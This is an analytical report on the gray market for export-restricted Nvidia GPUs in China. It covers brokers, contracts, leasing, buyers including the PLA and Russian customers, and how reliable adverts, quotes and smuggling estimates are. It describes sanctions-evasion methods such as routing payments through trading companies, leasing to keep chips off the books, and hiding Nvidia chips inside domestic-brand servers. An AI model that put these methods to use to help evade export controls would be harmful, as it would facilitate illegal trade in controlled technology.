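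DIGITIMES reports that some vendors of B200 servers advertised testing and after-sales support. A proper test runs all eight of a server's GPUs at full load for several hours, since one with a weak memory chip or a faulty NVLink connection may still switch on normally. Testing can also happen before the hardware enters China. Burke told ChinaTalk that he visited a testing firm in Taiwan and saw systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processors. When he asked where they were going, an employee said that a company in China had hired the firm and would receive the systems after the tests.

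Zhang's customer was satisfied with the servers, but the seller would cover only 10 percentage points of the 13 percent value-added tax. After the two sides settled this, the customer paid yuan to a company that belonged to Zhang's friends, which was supposed to pay the servers' owner in dollars. But the company rarely used its account, and the transfer did not go through. A mainland trading company eventually took over the payment on condition that it also handle customs and transport. It took a share for this, and Zhang earned nothing for several days of work.

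The owner had servers and the customer had money, but they needed a company that could make a large payment abroad and file customs papers. Trading companies do both every day. A distributor can do this itself or regularly pays another company to do it, which probably explains a good part of its advantage over a lone broker.

Buyers can also order servers that have not yet arrived. In early August Li quoted $1.35 million for a B300 server delivered to Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks. By September 8 the price had risen by more than 1 million yuan to 10.3 million yuan, with delivery in 4 to 8 weeks. Sellers wanted 15 million yuan or more for a server they could hand over immediately. Buyers who order ahead get a lower price because they have to wait and the server may never arrive.

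A purchase contract Li showed to Caijing divides part of this risk. If the seller delivers late, it owes the buyer 5 percent of the contract's value. If it sells the promised servers to someone else, it owes 30 percent and must return everything the buyer has paid, with interest. The refund clause implies the buyer pays at least part of the price in advance.

A 30 percent penalty is too low to deter sellers from breaking contracts when prices rise quickly. If a seller has promised a server for a price F and could now sell it to another buyer for S, breaking the contract brings in S instead of F and costs a penalty of 0.3F. The seller gains S − 1.3F, less a little interest, and so profits when the current price is more than about 30 percent above the agreed one. Zhou gave the example of a server promised at 7 million yuan that is worth 13 million when it arrives. The seller pays a penalty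 of 2.1 million and is still 3.9 million better off.

Li's contract would have failed this test on the day it was written. The contract price was 10.3 million yuan, so the seller would gain by breaking it once the current price passed about 13.4 million, and quotes in September were already above 15 million. Zhou believed that all the B300 servers available for immediate sale had come from broken contracts. He could not have known this about the whole market, but these prices make it plausible that many of them had.

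A buyer with a contract may also be unable to enforce it. Caijing warns that courts may not protect a contract for goods of irregular origin, in which case even the 30 percent depends on the seller's willingness to pay. The same problem arises if officials in another country seize the servers in transit. The buyer loses weeks at the least, and gets its advance payment back only if the seller is solvent and honest.

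Middlemen can also cause losses. Zhang once helped a company order more than 8 million yuan worth of memory chips from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. He and his partners sent the money to another middleman, who emptied the Hong Kong account and fled abroad. Zhang reported the theft to the Hong Kong police, but nobody recovered the money. The buyer bore the loss because it had given the instruction to pay.

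Gate of the Era sold its B200 servers with power units, cooling and software already installed, so that a data center could plug them in. According to CryptoRank, each is about the size of a suitcase and weighs about 150 kilograms with packaging. At full load, such a server draws around 14 kilowatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. An ordinary office lacks the wiring and cooling for several of them. This is one reason distributors sell mostly to data centers and their suppliers, and a start-up without a machine room may prefer to buy a few cards or rent.

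If a GPU fails, the buyer has to rely on the seller instead of Nvidia. In BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), Nvidia argues that building data centers with smuggled hardware is inefficient. The vendors Lau approached in 2023 offered no warranty, but a year later the Journal found some sellers making up for the missing support with their own three-year guarantees, which covered repairs and replacements. Buyers were still uneasy about these guarantees, which are worth little if the seller closes early, and several of the companies in this trade are less than three years old.

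### How the sellers' business changed in 2026

*存储巨头上市估值冲万亿*, the June 2026 roundup from Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that big Chinese internet companies used to buy computing hardware through intermediaries to hide who they were, but increasingly sign contracts themselves. One had bought more than 2,000 B300 servers and another between 1,000 and 2,000. By August, according to Leiphone, a company trying to buy perhaps 10,000 had told some suppliers to serve it first and limit their sales to a rival. A distributor that accepts such terms has a guaranteed customer but less to sell to everyone else, so the brokers who crowded into Shenzhen that summer were competing for what remained.

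Some of them looked for other work. Zhang, who had gone to prison for smuggling leopard cubs from Macau, was frightened by the legal risk of moving servers and decided to switch his main business to memory modules. He had not quite given up on servers, though. He told Caijing that he was sure he could get two H100s, and he asked its reporter to lend him 500 yuan.

Renting out servers has been a better business for people with capital. Lin Qian, a former partner at an overseas investment bank, planned to start an AI company with friends in 2025, but they concluded that they could not compete with the big technology companies in applications and built a data center in Guizhou province instead. Caijing reports that it has about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers, and that a large internet company rents all of them. Lin mainly regrets that they did not buy more while servers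 were cheap. An owner like Lin could sell at a large profit, but would then have to pay the higher price to replace the machines.

The remote access rule of November 2026 has shifted some hardware outside China from rental back to sale. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule took effect. CNBC spoke to three people for the report, including Jack Duhamel, the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. Duhamel said one seller cited the rule as its reason. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

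It is too early to tell how many of these B300s will end up in China. Data centers in Asia are trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers too, and a vendor in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a reseller that claimed to have B300 servers ready to ship to Russia. If that stock exists, it has never been part of the market inside China, although the seller is Chinese.

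## Who buys, and why they still want Nvidia

Companies that build data centers and rent them out are probably the biggest buyers of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, and large technology groups use much of it as their tenants. Start-ups, universities, government bodies and the armed forces buy smaller amounts. Some of these purchases appear in public records because institutions that spend public money often have to invite bids through tenders. A tender describes what the buyer wants, and a later award notice names the winning supplier, but neither proves that the goods arrived.

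### Data centers for rent

For a December 2025 article carried by NDTV (*Explained*, 2025), Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers that mention the H200. The article lists several data center projects. In July 2025, a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, asked for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year. In October, a company in Hubei filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company. Washington had not yet approved any H200 sales to China, so both companies presumably expected to use the gray market.

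The most ambitious plan was in Xinjiang, where land and electricity are cheap. A June 2025 tender there described a computing center with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the most powerful Chinese AI chip. That many H200s would fill 1,000 servers, about four times the largest shipment a seller had described to the New York Times a year earlier. The plan may never have been carried out in full. An operator earns rent on any chip that tenants will pay for, and the mix of hardware suggests this one expected to find tenants for both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

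The Guizhou data center that rents all its servers to one large internet company is a successful example of this business. Publicly traded companies that rent out computing power have also done well. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that one of them, Litong Electronics, made 271 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about nine times as much as a year earlier. The newspaper did not say which chips Litong owns.

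Evidence of chips in operation is rarer. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. That is only four servers, and they could belong to a China Telecom customer.

### How large companies keep the hardware off their books

Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear US sanctions, according to Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), who spoke to four industry sources for Reuters. The obvious threat is the Entity List, on which BIS names organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. A listing can cut a company off from a wide range of American technology, including products unrelated to AI. A small data center operator has much less to lose from a listing than Tencent or Alibaba.

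Under a leasing arrangement, the operator buys the servers in its own name and owns them. The technology company contracts for a set amount of computing power, pays monthly and sends its work over a network. Its accounts show a bill for computing services, with little information about the chips.

Contract length also affects how customers account for rentals. Under international accounting standards, a customer that controls a particular machine for more than a year normally has to record the right to use it as an asset. Leases of 12 months or less are exempt, as are service contracts that let the operator substitute other machines. Pan and colleagues describe one-year rentals of B300 servers, which would qualify for the exemption, but they don't say whether accounting is the reason for the one-year term.

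Leasing makes a violation harder to detect, but the lease may still be illegal under US law. General Prohibition Ten covers anyone who uses a chip knowing it was exported illegally, and a tenant that asks for B300s in China has good reason to suspect that it was. The operator takes on the risk of a seizure or a broken server, and presumably charges for it.

In June 2026, two months after Pan and colleagues published their report, Leiphone reported that big internet companies were increasingly signing purchase contracts themselves, for as many as 2,000 B300 servers. The two accounts may describe different companies, or the shortage may have persuaded some companies to accept a risk they had previously paid others to take.

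The large groups may also have traded chips with one another. Caijing reported in 2025 that Tencent and Alibaba bought GPUs from ByteDance after Washington restricted the H20 (Chen, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). ByteDance called the report untrue. Its supposed stockpile, worth 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion), looks too large if it consisted only of H20s, since Epoch AI estimates all of China's H20 imports since 2024 at just under $18 billion.

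### Start-ups

Start-ups that train large models need thousands of GPUs but can rarely afford them. Many rented capacity abroad until the US rule of November 2026. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.AI's next flagship model has since fallen behind schedule. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

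Smaller companies that build applications on finished models can use much less powerful hardware. In mid-2026 Tom's Hardware described Chinese companies buying servers with five-year-old A100s and modifying gaming cards to run AI models. A company whose model fits on one or two cards does not need the fast links between GPUs that make a B300 server so expensive.

### Universities and research institutes

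Universities want GPUs partly to attract researchers. One professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s, according to NDTV. A team from several leading institutions used only four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images.

The table lists purchases and attempted purchases by individual institutions. Some come from Baptista (2026), who searched procurement data for Supermicro servers, and others from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

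| Institution | Date of record | Hardware | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run AI institute, Hefei | June 2025 | Server with 8 H200s | Tender | NDTV |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | Supermicro system with 8 A100s | Purchase announced | Baptista |
| PLA Air Force Medical University | August 2025 | 8 H200s | Tender | NDTV |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | July 2025 to January 2026 | 4 A100s | Contract awarded | C4ADS |
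| Shanghai Maritime University | July 2025 to January 2026 | 2 A800s and 10 RTX 4090s | Tender | C4ADS |
| Beihang University | March 2026 | Workstation with 4 A100s | Purchase announced | Baptista |

The amounts are tiny by the standards of companies that train large models, and the chips in the completed deals are old. An A100 bought in 2026 may have reached China before the ban. The academy's supplier, a subsidiary of the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup, was not an authorized Nvidia distributor in June 2026, according to C4ADS.

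Tsinghua University buys more often. WireScreen (2026), a company that analyzes Chinese business records, counted 54 procurements there between November 2025 and May 2026, for hardware including A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s. WireScreen does not say whether the goods arrived or how the suppliers got them. C4ADS thinks its count of 56 chips at Chinese universities and institutes is almost certainly too low, because it includes only chips that documents name explicitly and would leave out a notice for "one AI server".

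### The armed forces

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has the largest collection of evidence on military buyers, covering more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. More than 540 records name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

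The records begin before the US restrictions, so some of the 247 may describe chips that were legal to export at the time. Nvidia could sell the A100 to China until 2022 and the A800 until late 2023. The H100 records are better evidence because the United States restricted that chip before its launch. The Wire China describes the named chips as ones that military units and academies sought. They did not necessarily acquire them all, since WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers.

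The biggest contract in the collection, which was certainly awarded, was for a cluster of 474 computers. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, ordered it for 396 million yuan from Digital China, a publicly traded distributor. That is about 835,000 yuan ($116,000) per computer, too little for eight H100s, so most of the computers probably had older or fewer chips.

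Some units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur, so that the order looked like a purchase of domestic equipment. Others rent computing power instead. The PLA's logistics force gave the computing company Paratera a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU hours. The hardware stays in a civilian data center, and the military sends its work there. In December 2025, Beihang's cybersecurity school issued a tender to rent H200-level computing power. Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military ties trying to get access to the H200.

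The military wants some of these GPUs for work other than AI. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force required its new servers, with A100-class chips, to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. GPUs suit this work because, like AI, it splits into many small calculations.

### Russian and Iranian customers

Cheng, a Shenzhen vendor, told the Washington Post that Russian and Iranian customers had been buying from him for four or five years, according to *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). US rules bar exports of advanced chips to both countries without a license. By his account, the sales began in 2021 or 2022, so the first ones may have been of hardware that China could still import freely.

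WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* provides further evidence of Russian demand. It identifies several Chinese companies that advertise Nvidia chips to Russians on public Telegram channels, in some cases for military use. Trade data show that one of these companies has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years, but they don't show whether the shipments included restricted GPUs. Russia is not developing leading AI models and uses advanced chips mainly in its defense industry. There is much less evidence about Iranian buyers, and neither they nor Russian buyers are likely to account for more than a small part of Shenzhen's sales.

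### Why demand has grown

Chinese models generated 32 percent of the world's tokens in March 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Pan and colleagues. They write that the share "nearly tripled", but a rise from 5 to 32 percent is more than sixfold, so there is an error somewhere. Either way, use of Chinese models clearly grew. MiniMax, Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) and Alibaba's Qwen each reported six or seven times as much token use in February and March as in December.

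Generating more tokens takes more hardware, though not all of it is in China. Many Chinese models are available for anyone to download, and companies in other countries run them on their own GPUs.

The B300 suits this work particularly well. It can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit ones. At that precision, DeepSeek's R1 needs about 336 GB, so it fits on two B300s with 288 GB each, and an eight-GPU server can hold four copies. Each copy can serve different users, which lowers the cost per token.

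### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through a software platform called CUDA. Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They write in Python with a library such as PyTorch, and when a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch calls a routine that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for the GPU.

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, has its own routines for common operations, so a standard model can often move to an Ascend chip with few changes. Moving is harder if a team has written its own CUDA routines, for example to speed up a new type of model. Engineers then have to rewrite those routines for the Ascend, check that they give matching results and tune them again for speed. They may have to repeat part of this work whenever the model's design changes.

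The cost of adapting software to non-Nvidia chips depends little on how many chips a buyer has. Suppose ten engineers need six months to adapt a company's software. A company with 50,000 GPUs will hardly notice the expense, but for a start-up with 200 it could cancel out any saving on the hardware. A university laboratory may have no such engineers, and much of the research code it downloads was written for Nvidia.

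### Training, inference and the limits of the H20

Inference, which means running a finished model, is easier to move to other chips than training is. A finished model takes up one byte per parameter at 8-bit precision, but a common training method needs about 16, because it also stores a more precise copy of each parameter, the latest correction to it and two running averages of past corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters this way takes about 1,120 GB, almost twice the memory of an eight-H100 server.

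Even a mid-sized model therefore takes several servers to train, and one slow link between them holds up the rest. If a chip fails, the run usually has to restart from its last saved state, and a subtle software error can spoil weeks of work. During inference, by contrast, an operator can send users to another server if one fails.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so a training run that takes 90 days on H100s would take about 600 days on the same number of H20s, assuming equal efficiency. A company could use almost seven times as many H20s instead, but it would need more electricity and more links between them.

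The return of a legal Nvidia chip, the H20, did not end demand for smuggled ones, partly because smuggled chips could be better value. In July 2025 an eight-GPU H20 server was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, while traders wanted more than 3 million for one with B200s, according to BNN Bloomberg. The B200 server has about 15 times the computing power, so a company that trained models got roughly five times as much computing for its money on the gray market. The comparison was closer for inference, since a B200 reads its memory only about twice as fast as an H20.

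### How much Huawei and others can supply

Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which the company launched in March 2026 and promotes for inference, was in short supply in the middle of that year. Large data center customers were still testing it at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. So even a buyer satisfied with the chip and CANN might have had to wait.

Manufacturing is the main obstacle. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding its output, and US rules make it hard for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung instead. AsiaOne reports that TSMC recently suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers and steered them toward its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are more than a decade old and unsuitable for a competitive AI chip.

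Even so, Chinese chips already have a large part of the market. In April 2026, Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese market and its American rival AMD had 4 percent, according to Pan and colleagues, which leaves about 41 percent for all other suppliers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were likely to expand their share significantly.

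### The move to Chinese chips in 2027

Nvidia's largest Chinese customers provide the best evidence against lasting demand for its chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters. AsiaOne reports that Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips next year, and that it may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Tencent is likely to buy mostly from Huawei and to order more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

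The companies seem to be making these plans more because they lost supply than because their preferences changed. They have not decided how much money to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the remote access rule. If they already preferred domestic chips, they would have little reason to wait. Total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies is also likely to slow, and Tencent's spending may fall. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the US rule "sets everyone back in China." If Huawei could deliver an equally good product in quantity, the money would go there instead of staying unspent.

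Beijing has also urged companies to avoid Nvidia chips, and for longer. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that officials sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest warnings for government and national security work. The internet regulator later told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report*, several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the chips.

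Officials justified that order by claiming Chinese processors had caught up with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Even if they had, they could still be well behind the B300, which is many times faster than the H20. The companies' interest suggests they would have bought more from Nvidia if the government had let them choose.

### Who can switch

The large technology groups are in the best position to switch to domestic chips, at least for inference. They have the engineers to adapt their software and enough servers to make the effort worthwhile, and some design their own chips. But they need more chips than Chinese factories can make. Training their best models on domestic hardware would be harder, and industry executives and analysts told Reuters that it could slow development.

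Ordinary companies that only run finished models can probably switch to Chinese chips too, if they can get them. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, many of whom were evaluating processors from Hygon and Cambricon. The sample is small, and the companies may not end up relying on the chips they evaluate, but they rarely need to train a large model from scratch.

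Data center operators will buy the chips their tenants want to rent. An operator that already owns B300s has good reason to keep them running, but it can fill its next building with Ascends if a large customer agrees to rent them.

Start-ups that train leading models have the fewest options. They compete on how soon they can release the next model, and they have fewer engineers to spare for rewriting software. They also compete with Tencent and ByteDance for Huawei's limited output. Moonshot's warning of a delay of six months or more suggests that it could not easily have replaced its overseas GPUs with domestic ones.

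Government offices face the strongest pressure to buy Chinese, and much of their work is inference that an Ascend can handle. Military and university researchers will probably switch more slowly, because their existing programs use CUDA and they often need only four or eight chips at a time. The gray market can fill orders that small, though it has far too little for a company that wants 10,000 servers. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a report that Chinese officials would approve H200 purchases only in "special circumstances", probably meaning university research laboratories.

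## What adverts, quotes and counts of sellers prove

It is hard to establish how much hardware the gray market can supply, because most public information about it comes from people trying to sell something. When journalists report that the B300 server is available in Shenzhen, they may mean only that a seller says he can get one. They may also mean that such a server is in China, that a buyer paid for one and received it, or that many buyers did. Journalists often don't distinguish between these claims of availability, existence, sale and volume, although good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

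In 2025, Chinese sellers took preorders for the B300 before Nvidia had launched it, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*. They promised quick delivery after the launch, and some may well have delivered. Their adverts were reasonable evidence that dealers expected to get the chip, but not that they had it in stock, because Nvidia's partners were not yet selling B300 servers anywhere.

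### Seven kinds of evidence

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest by how well each supports the claim that a sale took place.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Someone wants inquiries about the chip | Whether the seller has it or can get it |
| Photo or video | Such hardware existed somewhere | Where, when, and who owned it |
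| Quote | A price that a seller named on a certain day | Whether there is stock, and what buyers really pay |
| Inspected goods | The hardware exists in that place | Whether anyone sold it, and how it got there |
| Contract | Two parties agreed on goods and a price | Whether the goods arrived |
| Tender award | A named institution chose a named supplier | Whether the goods arrived; what private companies buy |
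| Test purchase | The seller delivered a real product | How many more the seller could deliver |

The order would be different for existence, where a server that a reporter has seen running is better evidence than any contract.

Posting an advert costs almost nothing, and brokers can advertise servers they have never seen. A photo adds little evidence, because anyone can copy one from another listing. Live video of a running server is better evidence, but the server would look the same in Malaysia as in Shenzhen.

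A quote is more specific than an advert but doesn't bind the seller. It is more credible when several people with different interests give the same figure. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story, based its price on several anonymous industry sources. They are better evidence than one stall's quote, unless they all heard the number from the same dealer.

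Inspecting hardware can prove that it exists, but not that anyone broke the law to get it. In Hong Kong, GamersNexus found a pile of GPUs that now need a license, and a professor there stressed that they were "legally obtained". He may have been right, since some could have arrived before the restrictions.

Financial records can support an inspection. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs of the B300's generation, at a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang of Megaspeed, which rented out Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shuoyao had pledged the chips as security for a loan, and that Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A lender loses money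 if its security doesn't exist, so the pledge is much better evidence that the hardware exists than a seller's photo. It still doesn't show that anyone bought the rack on the gray market. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Contracts are good evidence that a buyer and a seller agreed on something. They were weaker evidence of delivery in the summer of 2026, when B300 prices rose so fast that sellers could profit by breaking their contracts and paying the penalty.

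Tender awards are useful evidence because a public institution has to account for the money. Capital Brief's *China bought Nvidia chips despite US ban* summarizes a review in which Reuters found that dozens of Chinese entities had bought small quantities of A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s, none of them from Nvidia or a retailer it had approved. A later Reuters review, *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, covers what universities and research institutes obtained after Washington widened the ban in 2023. According to investingLive, Reuters examined hundreds of tender documents and identified 10 buyers. Each award is strong evidence of a purchase, but the awards are little help in estimating total volume, because private companies buy most of the hardware and don't publish tenders.

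A test purchase is the best evidence of a sale, since the buyer can open the product, read its serial number and run it. GamersNexus did this with one smuggled GPU. The method is practical for a card that costs a few thousand dollars, but public evidence is weakest for the most valuable products because no newspaper is likely to spend millions on a B300 server to test a seller.

Nvidia has made use of this uncertainty. When reports of Blackwell sales in China appeared in early 2025, it replied that anonymous traders "claiming to possess" the systems could not provide the support customers need, according to ARPU. The wording left open whether the traders had any Blackwell systems. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but it no longer holds as a general objection because people have since seen the hardware in warehouses and data centers.

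### The Washington Post's visit to Huaqiangbei

The best-known recent report on the trade rests mainly on quotes. Joshua Yang visited Huaqiangbei for an article that the Washington Post published on November 25, 2026 and the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. His inquiry first met with a denial, but after a few calls sellers were quoting $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server. They said the servers were in warehouses away from the market, and they wanted a deposit before showing him one. The Post did not authenticate any hardware.

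The visit is good evidence that a person with no special standing in the trade could quickly get a price for a B300 server a week after the new US rule took effect. It also shows that the initial denial meant little. It does not prove that any of the sellers had a server, that there was one in Shenzhen, or that anyone had ever paid $3 million for one.

The demand for a deposit is weak evidence of whether the stock was real. A swindler with no server would ask for money in advance, but so might an honest broker who has to persuade a suspicious owner to open a warehouse. Owners worry about informers and time-wasters, and a deposit deters both. A hidden warehouse isn't in itself a sign of fraud either, since one of Caijing's brokers saw a real B300 server in one.

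The quotes were also close together, with the highest 13 percent above the lowest. This could mean that Shenzhen has a going price that every dealer knows, or that the sellers were brokers who called the same few owners. If they were brokers, their quotes would be close together even if only one server was for sale.

Some of the later coverage claimed more than the visit showed. Stan wrote that Yang had found B300 servers for sale, which is accurate if "for sale" means that somebody offered them. Ferreira called the servers "openly for sale", although the first answer was a denial and the servers were out of sight. A headline on the website Political Wire described Nvidia's top chips as "still being sold", which presents offers as completed sales. All of these articles rely on the same visit, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

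The visit is more convincing because one of Caijing's brokers counted B300 servers in Hong Kong and Lava detected some on China Telecom's network. Such servers exist in China and dealers have delivered some, so at least some of the sellers who gave the Post quotes could probably have supplied one, though how many is unknown.

### Fraud, relabeled cards and stock offered twice

Some sellers offer hardware they don't have. Leiphone's insider described deals in which the supposed sellers only wanted information about the buyer. A buyer who pays a deposit on an unseen server also risks losing it to a middleman. A client of one of Caijing's brokers lost a deposit this way when trying to buy memory chips.

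Sellers of single cards usually do have a card to deliver, but it may not be the one they advertised. Sellers of counterfeit gaming cards have for years loaded altered firmware (the software built into a card) onto old, cheap models so that a computer displays the name of a newer one. This is hard with an H100, because the chip checks its firmware for Nvidia's digital signature. A dishonest seller can more easily describe a 40 GB A100 as the 80 GB version, or an A800 as an A100. A buyer can detect both with a short test that measures the card's memory and the speed of its links to other GPUs. Wear is harder to detect, because a GPU that has run at full load for three years may perform like a new one until it fails.

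There is little evidence on how often listings are fake or for counterfeit goods. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist collected Chinese listings for restricted GPUs. They thought it likely that at least some were fake or for counterfeit goods, but did not estimate what share.

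Honest sellers can also make the market look bigger than it is. Suppose an owner offers eight servers through five brokers, and each broker advertises all eight. Someone who adds up the adverts will count 40 servers. This mistake was easy to make in Shenzhen in August 2026, when the city had many brokers and few owners.

The same caution applies to the thousands of B300s that sellers reportedly offered after the remote access rule. Stan attributes that number to two people, who may have been describing some of the same chips. An owner in a hurry would probably approach more than one marketplace. The servers in Malaysia that Amir describes could contain some of those chips, or might not exist.

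Counting completed sales can still overstate how many servers China has gained. A server that passes from a distributor to a smaller dealer, then to a supplier and finally to a data center produces three real sales, each with its own contract, but adds only one server to China's total.

### What 132 listings add up to

Grunewald and Fist's work shows how a small set of listings can suggest a large number of GPUs. They ran automated searches for H100s and H200s on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com and on Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum where people also trade. They checked each result by hand and kept 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some Tieba sellers said how much stock they had, and these figures averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing.

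From this they derived an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. They don't spell out the sum in the main text, but the averages give almost exactly that number if one applies them to every listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

So a few sellers' claims on one forum seem to be the basis for the stock attributed to every other seller, including shops on Taobao and JD.com that gave no figure. The claims are hard to believe if they refer to goods in a warehouse. An average of 1,200 GPUs is 150 servers, worth $60 million at about $400,000 each. An owner of that much hardware would be unlikely to look for customers on a discussion forum. Many of these sellers were probably brokers repeating what a supplier said they could order.

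A rough estimate of the real stock, corrected for fake and repeated offers, is A × (1 − f) / k, where A is the advertised total, f is the share of it that doesn't exist, and k is the average number of times sellers advertise each real GPU. Nobody knows f or k. But if a fifth of the advertised GPUs didn't exist and sellers advertised each real one three times, 98,400 would shrink to about 26,000.

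The search also missed part of the market. It was not exhaustive, it left out A100s, and large deals rarely start with a public listing because big buyers go directly to distributors. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and rightly treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists. They also cite a Chinese start-up founder's estimate that the country had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, but this is not a count either.

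### From a count of sellers to a number of chips

Grunewald and Fist based their main estimate on a different method, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The simulation covers two ways of getting chips to China. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, they set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server manufacturers and send part of the hardware on to China. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips.

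CNAS (2023), by the same authors, put its best guess for that year in the hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands. It also gave a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. The later median is 11 times that 12,500, mostly because newspapers had meanwhile found sellers who handled hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

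Epoch AI adopted part of this method in April 2026 for the resale half of its model, which estimates smuggling from what dealers sell inside China. The other half starts from chips that went missing abroad. The resale calculation for 2024 has three inputs:

- The number of vendors has a 90 percent range of 38 to 150. It draws on the newspaper investigations of that year, which counted more than 70 sellers in one case and nearly 100 in another.
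- The number of chips that each vendor sells in a year has a 95 percent range of 204 to 12,000, or 17 to 1,000 a month.
- The share of smuggled chips that pass through such intermediaries has a median of 82 percent and a 90 percent range of 57 to 96 percent. End users arrange the rest themselves.

Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for the number of vendors, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The middle of such a range is the square root of the product of its ends. For vendors that is √(38 × 150), or about 75.5, and the same calculation for annual sales gives √(204 × 12,000), or about 1,565. Multiplying them gives the chips sold through vendors:

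75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

If these are 82 percent of the total, the total is 118,000 / 0.82, or about 144,000 chips. This is very close to the CNAS median but does not independently confirm it, because the ranges for vendors and volumes follow CNAS.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Estimated chips smuggled in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
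| Number of vendors | 38 to 150 | 73,000 to 286,000 |
| Chips per vendor per year | 204 to 12,000 | 19,000 to 1.1 million |
| Share through intermediaries | 96% to 57% | 123,000 to 207,000 |

The estimate depends far more on sales per vendor than on any other input. The highest result in the sales-per-vendor row is 59 times the lowest, compared with about four times for the number of vendors. If all three inputs were at their extremes together, the estimate could range from 8,000 to 3.2 million chips, though that is very unlikely.

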